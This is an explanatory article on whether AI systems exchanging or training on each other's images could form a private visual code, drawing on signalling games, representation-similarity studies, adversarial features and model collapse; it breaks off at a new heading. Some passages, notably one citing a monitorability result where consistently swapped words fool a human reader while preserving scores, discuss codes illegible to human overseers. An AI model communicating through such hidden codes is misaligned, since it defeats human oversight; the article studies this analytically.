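# Could AI systems develop a shared visual language by exchanging images?

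## What would count as a shared visual language

A shared visual language between AI systems would be a set of images whose meaning depends on a convention between the systems rather than on what a person would see in them. Whether one could form is now a practical question, because AI systems make pictures, read pictures made by other systems, and sometimes train on them. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image models alone, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

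An image channel is any arrangement in which one system receives a picture made by another. Suppose two systems can send each other only pictures, and the first has to convey what is in a photograph of a ship. Early on it draws a ship, and the second system answers "ship". Many thousands of rounds later it draws three blue stripes, and the second system still answers "ship", though a person would see only stripes. The systems may have developed a private language, but the stripes alone aren't enough to show this. They could be what remains of the waves in the first drawing, in which case an observant outsider might work out their meaning. Or both systems might connect blue stripes with ships because they learned from the same photographs, and would have done so without ever exchanging a picture.

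The sending system is an image generator, a model that produces pictures, usually from a text prompt. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes two main ways of building one. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Autoregressive models predict a picture one token at a time, where each token is a small unit from a fixed visual vocabulary.

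The receiver is a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. *Argus-Unified* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a component called a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and training aligns these with the lists that represent words. These lists, called embeddings, are how the model represents images and text internally. Things the model treats as similar have embeddings that are close together. Some newer models can both read and make images, so a single system can be either the sender or the receiver.

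### Representations, motifs, codes and languages

Four different findings about such systems can all look like a common language, and they call for very different evidence.

The weakest sense of a shared visual language is a shared representation, which means that two models place the same things near one another in their embeddings. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, reported that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. Later tests narrowed the claim. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. In either case, the models can agree without communicating, as two thermometers in the same room do.

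A shared motif is a kind of picture that the systems all keep drawing, whatever they started from. For example, two image generators might each begin from hundreds of different prompts and both drift towards lighthouses at dusk. Similar embeddings would not guarantee a shared motif, since two models can sort pictures alike and still draw different ones. But if a lighthouse turns up whatever the subject was, the receiver can't learn anything about the subject from it, so a motif is a poor candidate for a signal.

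A code is a set of conventions that lets a receiver learn something about what the sender saw or intends from how the picture changes with the subject. In *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks to play a drawing game. They illustrate the idea with a drawing of a rooster that is simplified over repeated games until little more than the comb is left, yet the partner can still tell the rooster from a cup, a rabbit, a sheep and another bird. Similar representations can help agents develop a code, but they are not a code themselves. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) paired agents with different vision encoders. The agents still arrived at shared sequences of symbols by exchanging them, but agreement fell as the encoders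 grew less alike.

A visual language is a code made of images whose parts can be recombined to express new meanings. In musical notation, for example, a note's height on the staff gives its pitch and its shape gives its length, so a player can read combinations they have never seen before. A code of forty drawings for forty objects may have no such parts, in which case a forty-first object requires a new drawing that users must learn.

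### Lewis's signalling game

Turning a motif into a code requires a convention. The standard formal model of a convention is a game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. Chance picks one of several states of the world. A sender observes the state and sends a signal to a receiver, who observes only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one correct act, and both players score only if the receiver chooses it.

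The smallest version has two states, two signals and two acts. Suppose the states are "ship" and "cat", the signals are a picture of stripes and a picture of dots, and the acts are answering "ship" and answering "cat". If the sender always uses one picture for ships and the other for cats, and the receiver always gives one answer to stripes and the other to dots, each side has two possible rules.

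| | Receiver answers "ship" to stripes, "cat" to dots | Receiver answers "cat" to stripes, "ship" to dots |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender draws stripes for ship, dots for cat** | always right | always wrong |
| **Sender draws dots for ship, stripes for cat** | always wrong | always right |

Two of the four combinations are perfect, and Lewis called these signalling systems. The game favours neither, so stripes mean "ship" only because both players happen to use them that way. Skyrms (2008) points out in *Signals* that swapping the signals for both players leaves every payoff unchanged.

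A signalling system can arise without anyone planning it. Skyrms describes a simple form of learning that works like drawing coloured balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, with a colour for each signal, and the receiver has one urn for each signal, with a colour for each act. Whenever a round succeeds, each player adds a ball of the colour just drawn to the urn it came from. For the two-state game with equally likely states, Skyrms and three co-authors proved that this process ends in a signalling system with probability one, though early luck decides which of the two possible systems it is. The proof covers only this smallest game. With three or more states, the game also has equilibria in which two states share a signal and the receiver has to guess between them.

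Lewis's own definition of a convention requires more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007), a convention is a regularity in how a group handles a recurring situation, such that everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. There must also be another regularity that would have worked. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would work if everyone did it. Lewis also required all of this to be common knowledge in the group, and it is hard to say what common knowledge would mean for a pair of neural networks.

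That requirement seems unnecessary. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one. He argued that its speech is still conventional, because the arbitrariness depends on the situation, not on anyone's beliefs about it. Skyrms's urns have no beliefs at all. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) loosens the definition in another way by arguing that a single individual can have conventions that coordinate their past and future selves. If that is right, two copies of one model could have a convention, and so could one model that reads back its own earlier pictures. For AI systems, then, a convention can be defined more weakly as a pairing of sign and meaning that works because both parties use it, where another pairing would have worked just as well.

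### The referential game

Researchers who study communication between neural networks mostly work with a relative of Lewis's game, the referential game, in which a sender's message must let a receiver pick the right item from several. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, gave it a form that many later experiments follow:

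1. The experimenters draw two images at random and mark one as the target.
2. The sender receives both images and learns which is the target.
3. It sends one symbol from a fixed vocabulary, whose symbols mean nothing at the start.
4. The receiver gets the symbol and the two images in random order, and chooses one.
5. Both score 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The only training signal was success in the game. After 50,000 rounds, the pairs chose correctly in 99 to 100 per cent of test games, with images of 463 kinds of object.

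One of Lazaridou and colleagues' sender designs reached 99 per cent success with only two symbols, even when it had a hundred available, so a near-perfect score does not imply a rich vocabulary. The symbols seemed to fall roughly into living and non-living things. Since that label would not help when both images showed animals, and the sender could see both images, the symbols probably expressed some comparison between them. To make the networks rely on the kind of object and not on incidental details of a photograph, the researchers also ran a version in which the two players got different pictures of the same things, such as a Chihuahua for the sender and a Boston terrier for the receiver. Success stayed between 92 and 100 per cent.

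In another variant, the receiver has no line-up to choose from and must rebuild the sender's item from the message. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) sharply distinguishes this from choosing from a line-up, which rewards messages that rule out the alternatives. Rebuilding is scored only on how close the result is to the sender's item.

### Counting what an image tells

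A success rate depends on how many options the receiver had, so a measure that allows for this is useful. Mutual information is how many bits a message tells the receiver about its subject, on average. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Written out, with S for the subject and M for the message,

I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S | M)

where H(S) is the receiver's uncertainty about the subject before the message arrives, and H(S | M) is the average uncertainty left afterwards.

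With four equally likely subjects, such as cat, dog, ship and plane, two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one, so H(S) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the sender draws a different picture for each subject, no uncertainty remains and the pictures carry 2 bits. If it draws dots for both cat and dog, and stripes for both ship and plane, either picture leaves two equally likely candidates, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The pictures then carry 2 − 1 = 1 bit, and the receiver is right half the time. If the sender draws a lighthouse for everything, the pictures carry 0 bits and the receiver can only guess, so it is right a quarter of the time.

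Sometimes there are too few signals. Skyrms analyzes a game with three equally likely states and only two signals, in which a sender and receiver can be right at most two times in three. The signals then carry about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the state.

Bits measure how well the messages separate the subjects, but not what the messages mean. In the table above, the two "always wrong" combinations carry a full bit, as the perfect ones do. Denamganaï proves a related result for a system in which one model describes another model's internal state in English and a third model rebuilds the state from the description. If the words are swapped consistently and the rebuilding model undoes the swap, every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who takes the text at face value now reads false statements.

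Mutual information also does not distinguish a code from ordinary pictures. A plain photograph of a cat, a dog, a ship or a plane carries 2 bits too, if the four subjects are equally likely.

### Iconic and symbolic signs

The photographs and the stripes come to mean something in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* explains how the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce divided signs into three kinds. An icon stands for its object through a shared quality, as a portrait does. An index stands for its object through a real connection, as smoke does for fire. A symbol stands for its object through a general or conventional link, as the word "man" does.

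Anyone who can see the resemblance can therefore understand an iconic sign. An outsider, meaning a person or model that took no part in the exchange, can look at a drawing of a ship and name it. Understanding smoke as a sign of fire takes some knowledge of fires, but an outsider can get that from the world without studying the people who use the sign. To understand a symbolic sign such as the stripes, an outsider has to learn how one particular pair uses it, because neither looking harder at the stripes nor knowing more about ships is enough. The messages in Lazaridou's game were symbolic from the first round, because a vocabulary item has no appearance. A picture can begin as an icon and gradually become a symbol.

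*Visual resemblance and interaction history jointly constrain pictorial meaning* (Hawkins, Sano and colleagues, 2023) measured this in people. One member of each pair drew a chair and the other had to pick it out from four similar ones. Partners were right 76 per cent of the time on the first drawing and 90 per cent on the eighth, although the drawings used fewer and fewer strokes. Outsiders who later saw one pair's drawings in order improved by about 16 percentage points, roughly as much as the partners had, while those who saw a sequence spliced together from many pairs improved by about 6. So the improvement came mainly from following a single pair's history, and outsiders who did this from the start picked up much of the convention. The drawings kept the parts that distinguished a chair from the similar ones, so they never became arbitrary scribbles. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that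 resemblance and convention work together along a continuum.

### Three conditions for a code

Images exchanged between AI systems amount to a code if they meet three conditions:

1. **The images inform a partner.** A receiver that took part in the exchange learns something about the subject from them, so that mutual information is above zero and the receiver puts it to use. A shared motif fails here.
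2. **They inform an outsider less.** If a stranger does as well as the partner, the images are working as ordinary pictures.
3. **The pairing could have been otherwise.** Some other assignment of images to subjects would have served the same systems as well, and a different history could have led them to it.

The third condition is needed because an outsider can do badly for reasons unrelated to convention. Two models with the same vision encoder may both detect a faint texture that a person, or a model with another encoder, cannot. They would then meet the first two conditions merely because they share an encoder.

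Arbitrariness is also the condition that systems are most likely to meet only in part. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor argues that it comes in degrees, depending on how likely a given outcome was to emerge. The rooster is an intermediate case, because another pair might have settled on the tail feathers instead of the comb but would have been very unlikely to settle on the handle of a cup.

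## Why separately trained models already represent images alike

Two models can both represent ships as similar to ferries without having exchanged anything. To tell whether exchanging images has produced a shared code, researchers therefore need to know how much the models had in common beforehand. They have compared well over a hundred vision models, and how similar the models appear depends a good deal on the measure used.

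### Measuring the likeness of two models

Researchers usually compare two models by giving both the same collection of images and checking whether images that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. They can't compare the embeddings number by number, because one model may use 768 numbers for an image and another 1,024, and the tenth number in one embedding has no counterpart in the other.

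The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares two models' nearest neighbours one image at a time. For example, the five photographs closest to a photograph of a ship might show a ferry, a tanker, a yacht, a harbour and a lighthouse in the first model. In the second model, they might show the same ferry, tanker and yacht, plus a whale and a surfer. The models share three of the five neighbours, so the score for this photograph is 3/5 = 0.6. The score for the pair of models is the average over all the photographs. Neither the order of the neighbours nor their distance from the ship affects the score.

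Some neighbours will match by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average, where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of images. With five neighbours and 101 photographs, the average is 5/100 = 0.05, so a score of 0.6 would be far above chance.

Centred kernel alignment compares two models across the whole collection of images. For each model, it builds a table of how similar every image is to every other. It subtracts the averages, so that a model doesn't score higher just for representing all images as fairly similar, and then measures how closely the two tables correlate. A score of 1 means the tables have the same pattern apart from overall scale, and 0 means they are unrelated. The comparison includes similarities between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.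 Huh and colleagues, who give that example, preferred the neighbour score partly for this reason. Another common measure, representational similarity analysis, ranks all pairs of images by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained for different purposes, on different data and even on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, photographs and captions are both shadows of the same world, and a good enough model can infer that world from either.

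As part of their evidence, Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models by how many of a standard set of visual tasks each could do well. The models that did well on many tasks had similar embeddings, while the weaker ones varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it placed close together matched the pictures that the vision models placed close together. However, the scores, which measure the share of nearest neighbours two models have in common, only reached about 0.16. With ten neighbours and roughly a thousand images, that is about sixteen times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this shows strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

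Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might converge. An embedding that works for a thousand tasks has to satisfy more constraints than one that works for ten, so there are fewer possible embeddings. If there is a best one, larger models are more likely to get near it. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should keep a very large model from learning an elaborate representation that other models don't share. They acknowledge that models may also be converging partly because developers often try to imitate human reasoning and all build for the same hardware.

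For an idealized world they can prove convergence. Suppose a model learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Its best strategy is to give two observations a and b embeddings whose similarity, up to a constant, is

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. If lighthouses turn up near ships ten times as often as chance predicts, it is log 10, and if they turn up only as often as chance predicts, it is log 1, which is 0. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and exactly one caption, pictures would occur together just as often as the matching captions do, so a model trained on pictures and a model trained on captions would end up with the same table of similarities.

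Real pictures and captions don't match up like this, because some things that are easy to write down, such as a belief in freedom of speech, are very hard to photograph, and no caption records everything in a photograph. The proof explains why we should expect some similarity between the models' representations, but not how much.

### What later tests changed

Gröger and colleagues found two ways the scores could rise without any convergence. First, when embeddings are long and images are few, unrelated embeddings resemble each other by chance, and the effect grows with the length of the embedding. Second, each layer of a network produces its own embedding, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Models with more layers therefore have more chances of a high score by accident. More capable models tend to have longer embeddings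 and more layers, so both effects would look like convergence.

Their remedy is to shuffle the images, so that each embedding in one model is paired with the embedding of some unrelated item in the other, and to compute the score again. Many repetitions show what luck alone can produce. They set a threshold that luck exceeds only about 5 per cent of the time and rescale the original score:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

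Scores below the threshold count as 0. For example, with a threshold of 0.2, an observed score of 0.36 becomes 0.16/0.8 = 0.2. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) then questioned the part that had survived. In a collection of a thousand images, the nearest neighbour of a ship may be the only other picture with water in it, so two models can agree on it because there is no closer match. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million images, the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. The upward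 trend also flattened for recent language models when the researchers ranked them by tests of reasoning and knowledge. On this evidence, vision and language models share only a rough sorting into categories.

Pairs of models that take the same kind of input did much better, with scores that stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. This comparison is more relevant to AI systems exchanging images, since both systems have to handle images.

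Estimates of how alike vision models are differ widely. Koepke and colleagues used representational similarity analysis and found correlations of about 0.95 within a family of vision models and 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3, successive generations of one design. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports correlations of typically 0.2 to 0.5 across a more varied set of models, using a different set of images. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of models, so we can't assume a correlation of 0.9 between two systems from different companies.

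To examine what the agreement consists of, He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, fitted a simple map that predicts a vision model's embedding of a photograph from a language model's embedding of its caption, and another in the opposite direction. The predictions were poor in the early layers and best in the middle to late ones. Turning the photographs grey or tilting them by 15 degrees did not noticeably worsen the predictions. Cutting away the background made them worse, and cutting away the objects made them worse still. Scrambling the words of the captions did the most damage to predictions of text from images. When people compared two pictures generated from the same prompt, the ones they preferred also had embeddings that matched the prompt's more closely.

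That last result can be consistent with the finding that vision and language models agree only roughly. A fitted map can recover information that two models arrange differently, whereas a comparison of neighbours uses each model's arrangement without adjustment. The common structure that He and colleagues measured is a shared representation, although they call it a shared semantic code.

Philosophers have objected to inferring similar meanings from similarity scores. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such scores can't solve the disjunction problem, which is how to decide which of several things a representation is about. One model may group photographs by whether they show a ship and another by whether they show open sea. If nearly every ship in the collection is at sea, photographs will have the same neighbours in both models, and only something like a ship in dry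 dock would reveal the difference. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings share structure but rejects the Platonic explanation, arguing that representations can't converge to reality because reality is not itself a representation. Neither objection refutes the measured similarity, but the first matters for communication because two systems could appear to understand each other for a long time before exchanging a picture that they interpret differently.

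### What vision models have in common

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compiled the most detailed inventory so far of what vision models share, in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They gave 162 models the same 22,248 photographs of objects and broke each model's table of similarities between the photographs down into 50 dimensions. A dimension might run from pictures unrelated to food to pictures that plainly show it. They checked how consistently each dimension turned up in the other models. After a correction for chance, the scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54, where 1 would mean that every model had the dimension.

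When people looked at the top pictures for each dimension, they found no pattern in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most shared. Four in five of the most shared dimensions had to do with the kind of object, either alone or together with its appearance. However, the dimensions peculiar to a single model accounted for as much of that model's table of similarities as the common ones did.

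Two separately trained systems would probably start out with little they could use to communicate privately. The large-scale structure they share is mostly structure that people can name, so people will also be able to understand pictures that rely on it. Each model also has plenty of structure that people can't name, but most of it is unfamiliar to the other model, which would have to learn it.

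It is less clear why some models are more alike than others. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compared 435 pairs of models and found more agreement when both had trained on more text and images. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found, as Huh and colleagues had, that vision models that generalize well resemble each other more than weak ones do. Mahner and colleagues, however, found no link between a model's share of common dimensions and its size or accuracy, and a larger training set made no difference in a comparison of six models with six others. They counted recurring dimensions rather than scoring overall agreement, which may explain some of the conflict. The training task did matter in one comparison of otherwise identical networks, where those trained to recognize objects had more in common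 with other models than those trained to remove noise.

### Features that people do not notice

What models share is usually legible to people, with an important exception. Photographs contain faint regularities that help predict what they show but that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call these non-robust features because a change too small for a person to see can make them predict the wrong label. Visible features such as ears and tails survive such a change, but ordinary training doesn't favour them, and a network will use whatever predicts the label.

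To test this, the researchers made a training set that looks mislabelled to a person. Each picture visibly showed one class, such as a dog, but its label and faint features belonged to another, such as a cat. They trained new networks on these pictures and tested the networks on ordinary photographs. If the faint features had been noise, the networks should have learned nothing useful. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, guessing would get 10 per cent right and ordinary training gave 95 per cent. The new networks got 63 per cent right when the wrong labels were random, and 44 per cent when each class always had the same wrong label, which made the visible content misleading.

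Separately trained networks also learn many of the same faint features. Ilyas and colleagues used one network to help make a set of this kind, then trained five different architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from the set were also misled most often by image changes designed to fool that network. They argue that the features are in the photographs, so networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn them.

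It is uncertain why people miss these features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that human eyesight may not be sharp enough, or that people can't take in a pattern spread thinly over a whole image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which disputes Ilyas and colleagues' account, describes the features as noise-like and meaningless to people.

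Later work has also narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that rely on predictive features from those that exploit blind spots of one particular trained network. There is no reason to expect another network to share those blind spots. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes another mechanism. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and a small change to an image can strengthen one while weakening another. Regularities in the data influence which concepts overlap, so a change that affects one network should also affect others with similar representations.

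None of this contradicts the list of common dimensions, because Mahner and colleagues' method gives most weight to whatever separates images most strongly. It would barely detect a feature that shifts an embedding only slightly.

Two AI systems could therefore respond in the same way to a feature of a picture that no person can see, even if their vision encoders differ. A third model trained on similar photographs would probably respond that way too, so the feature would not be a private code between the first two.

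### Communication between different vision networks

*Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence on how far this likeness helps two systems communicate. It tested seven existing vision networks in a referential game. Four were convolutional networks, which analyze an image starting from small patches, and three used attention, which relates distant parts of an image directly. Five had learned to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection. One had learned from the same photographs without labels, and one from a different collection.

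The researchers froze all seven networks so that their image processing could not change, then added small trainable layers for communication. The sender's layer turned its network's output for the target image into a message, which was a list of 16 or 64 numbers, not a picture. The receiver's layers turned each of 64 candidate images into a list of the same length, and the receiver chose the image whose list was closest to the message. Random guessing would succeed 1.6 per cent of the time. Training adjusted the layers on both sides together after each batch of games.

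With 16 numbers, pairs built on the same network averaged 99 per cent and pairs built on different networks averaged 95 per cent. With 64 numbers, pairs built on different networks also reached 99 per cent. Mahaut and colleagues then trained all seven as one community, pairing senders and receivers at random, and the average over all 49 pairings was 97 to 98 per cent.

New agents quickly learned to communicate with an established pair or community. The researchers froze the existing agents' communication layers and added an agent with a different vision network, so that only the newcomer could adapt. With 64-number messages, every newcomer reached at least 90 per cent, and did so sooner than a whole community could train from scratch. Four networks not used in the earlier experiments all passed 95 per cent after one pass through the training images.

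The messages carried over to unfamiliar images less evenly. The table gives average accuracy with 64-number messages and no further training.

| Test images | Same network | Different networks | Community of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of familiar kinds of object | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Kinds of object absent from the training games | 95% | 82% | 72% |
| All candidates of one kind, such as magpies | 47% | 49% | 37% |
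| Places | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Celebrity faces | 98% | 48% | 38% |
| Small, blurry photographs of objects | 81% | 26% | 28% |

Random guessing would score about 3 per cent in the magpie test, which had 32 candidates, and 1.6 per cent in the others. Results for the community varied greatly from pair to pair on several of these tests. Still, different networks could communicate fairly well about kinds of object absent from training, though they had more trouble telling apart objects of the same kind. The agents did no better than chance on patches of random noise, which suggests that they were not simply matching pixels.

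The messages depended considerably on convention. Within the community, different senders used very similar messages for the same image. When senders came from separately trained pairs, their messages for the same image differed about as much as one sender's messages for two different images. The networks and photographs were the same in both cases, so the difference came from who had trained with whom.

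The sender's layer had at most 264,000 adjustable numbers, compared with more than 20 million in each vision network, and training succeeded quickly. Mahaut and colleagues suspect this was because the networks had already learned to extract comparable information. But the researchers found no significant correlation between how alike two networks were and how well or how fast the pair learned to communicate. This is fairly weak evidence against their explanation, because almost every pair did nearly perfectly and six of the seven networks had learned from the same photographs, which left little variation to explain. Agreement did fall in experiments by Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi, where the agents' encoders differed more. Prior likeness probably does make a code easier to establish, although nobody has measured how much.

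Similar representations do not by themselves give two networks a shared code. Mahaut and colleagues also ran the game without any communication layers. They sorted each network's embeddings into clusters, the sender named the target's cluster, and the receiver picked an image from that cluster at random. Pairs with the same network got about 50 per cent right, since their clusters were the same. For pairs with different networks, the researchers tried several ways of matching the two sets of clusters, but accuracy was barely above chance. A cluster label is a crude message, and a better one might have raised accuracy. But the same networks reached 95 per cent or more after training together, because only then did sender and receiver have a common rule for which message went with which image.

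## What happens when models are trained on one another's images

In Mahaut and colleagues' experiments, different networks came to understand each other because they trained together. Most image generators never do. They can still influence each other, because pictures made by one company's generator may end up in the training data of another's. The loop has four steps:

1. People use generator A and post some of its pictures online.
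2. The developers of generator B collect pictures from the web, including some of A's, and add them to the data they already have.
3. They train a new version of B to produce pictures like those in the mixture.
4. People post B's pictures, and A's developers collect some of them for A's next version.

Researchers call each round of retraining a generation. B receives pictures that A made, so this loop is an image channel in the loosest sense, though nobody in it is sending a message and people decide which pictures to post.

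It is hard to say how much models are trained on one another's images, because developers have disclosed little about their training data since 2023. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) pieced together earlier disclosures about language models. They found that developers usually kept some old data and added newer material from the web, and that many used the same public collections.

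### How models lose variety

In the simplest loop, a single model trains only on its own output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named the outcome model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). As Vu and colleagues summarize it, generated data seldom contain the rarer things in the original data, so each version of the model loses more of them, and eventually the model can't produce anything meaningful. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues had described a similar loss of quality and diversity in image generators, which they called model autophagy disorder.

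A model with one adjustable number can show why variety disappears. Suppose a fifth of a generator's harbour scenes contain a lighthouse. Its developers take 100 of these scenes, count those with lighthouses, and set the next version to draw lighthouses at that rate. By chance, the sample might contain 17 or 24 instead of 20. Nothing corrects the difference, so the rate drifts from one generation to the next until a sample has lighthouses in none of its scenes or all of them, after which the rate cannot change. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows simulations of this process starting from a rate of 0.2, and the rate tends to zero or one in every run.

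If p is the rate, p(1 − p) measures how mixed the scenes are. On average, each generation multiplies this quantity by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of scenes in the sample. With 100 scenes, half the variety is gone after about 69 generations, and with 1,000 it takes about 693. The average rate across many runs stays at a fifth, so about one run in five should end with a lighthouse in every harbour, which is something close to a motif produced by luck alone.

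Vu and colleagues report that, in many studies, errors stayed within a fixed limit when developers added generated data to the original data instead of replacing the original.

### Two models that learn from each other

With two models, a second effect appears, which is that they become more alike. Suppose each model is just a mean fitted to its training data, such as the average colour of its sunsets on a scale from 0 (yellow) to 100 (red). In each generation, a share a of each model's data comes from the other model and the rest from itself. The new means are

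m_A′ = (1 − a) m_A + a m_B

m_B′ = (1 − a) m_B + a m_A

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the new gap between the models, g′, in terms of the old gap, g:

g′ = (1 − 2a) g

If A starts at 30, B starts at 70 and a is 0.1, the means after one generation are 34 and 66, and the gap has shrunk from 40 to 32. After ten generations the gap is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of its original size. Both models' mean colours are then close to 50, midway between their starting values.

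Now suppose that a share h of each model's data consists of its own real photographs, and that the means of the two photograph collections differ by D. The remaining share, 1 − h, is generated data, divided between the two models as before. The gap becomes

g′ = hD + (1 − h)(1 − 2a) g

It stops changing when g′ equals g, which happens at

g = hD / (1 − (1 − h)(1 − 2a))

| Share of own real photographs (h) | Gap after many generations, with a = 0.1 |
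|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.36D |
| 0.5 | 0.83D |
| 1 | D |

So a small amount of private data keeps the models noticeably apart, and when half the data is private they hardly converge. How the models' outputs are mixed also matters. Vu and colleagues analyze a more general version with any number of models, each fitted by linear regression, that all draw equally on one pool of their combined output. For two models this means a = 0.5, and the gap falls to hD in a single generation.

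The toy model tracks only a mean, so it can't show the loss of variety described above. It also leaves out that developers filter what they collect, that people post the pictures they like best, and that generators with different designs won't learn the same thing from the same picture. Finally, it has one number for all sunsets, whereas a code depends on how pictures differ from one subject to another.

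### Experiments with several models

Vu and colleagues tested their theory on three copies of a small language model. They trained one copy on school mathematics and the other two on different sets of science questions, and then retrained all three for 15 generations. When the models didn't use each other's output, each did worse on the others' subjects. When half of the training data came from the common pool, their scores on each subject became similar. The models had learned something from each other's private data without training on it directly. The experiment used only text, and Vu and colleagues left image generation to future work.

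Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and BLIP-2, a vision-language model that wrote captions, starting with 1,000 captioned photographs. They compared three arrangements over ten generations. In the first, each model trained alone on its own output. In the second, before each round of training, a frozen copy of BLIP-2 wrote new captions for Stable Diffusion's pictures, and a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion drew new pictures for BLIP-2's captions. In the third, both models kept training on the pairs of pictures and captions they produced together.

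The researchers scored the pictures by Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of a set of pictures are from those of real photographs. They scored the captions by counting the word sequences shared with captions written by people.

| Arrangement, after ten generations | Distance from real photographs (lower is better) | Overlap with human captions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
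| Each model alone | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| Frozen partner relabels | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Both models keep training | 312.5 | 0.009 |

The models therefore got worse fastest when they adapted to each other. The distance for the joint run is about 60 points higher than for the generator alone. Hu and colleagues give no margin of error for the joint run, but the margins of error for the other two arrangements are only 5 to 8 points.

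These scores compare the output with human-made pictures and captions, so they can't show whether the two models had begun to form a code. If the generator had started to draw stripes for ships and BLIP-2 had learned to caption stripes as ships, the pictures would have scored badly even if BLIP-2 identified every ship correctly. To detect a code, the researchers would have had to test whether BLIP-2 identified what the pictures stood for better than an outsider did.

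A private code seems unlikely to have developed, at least when the generator trained alone, because its pictures were becoming plainer images of the thing named, which an outsider can still recognize. The spread of their embeddings shrank about four times as fast as when the generator trained on real photographs. Backgrounds lost details that the captions didn't mention, so the pictures matched their captions more closely.

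Some changes were unrelated to the captions. Colours became more saturated, and when the prompts named only an occupation, more of the people in the pictures were women. Hu and colleagues suspected that the generator associated saturated colours with women. When they reduced the saturation after each generation, the gender shift reversed for most occupations. Drift in one feature can apparently cause drift in another that seems unrelated.

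*Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (Gao and Li, 2025) mathematically analyzes a simplified text model and image model that train on each other's output. The text model is a list of probabilities over a fixed set of texts, such as hashtags. For each text, the image model has a distribution of possible pictures with a mean and a spread. In each generation, the text model samples texts and the image model generates pictures for them. The text model then raises the probability of the texts most likely to have produced those pictures, and the image model refits each distribution to a sample of its own pictures.

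If only the text model updates, it ends up repeating a single text, unless the images look the same whatever the text. If only the image model updates, the variety of images for each text shrinks exponentially. When both update, each makes the other collapse faster, and images for rarer texts lose their variety soonest. A steady supply of outside texts and images prevents both the repetition and the loss of variety.

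The pictures in Gao and Li's system might become more informative for a while. As the clouds shrink, they overlap less, so a picture identifies its text more reliably. But the text model also uses fewer and fewer texts, and once it uses only one, the pictures carry no information.

### Chains of learners drift towards their biases

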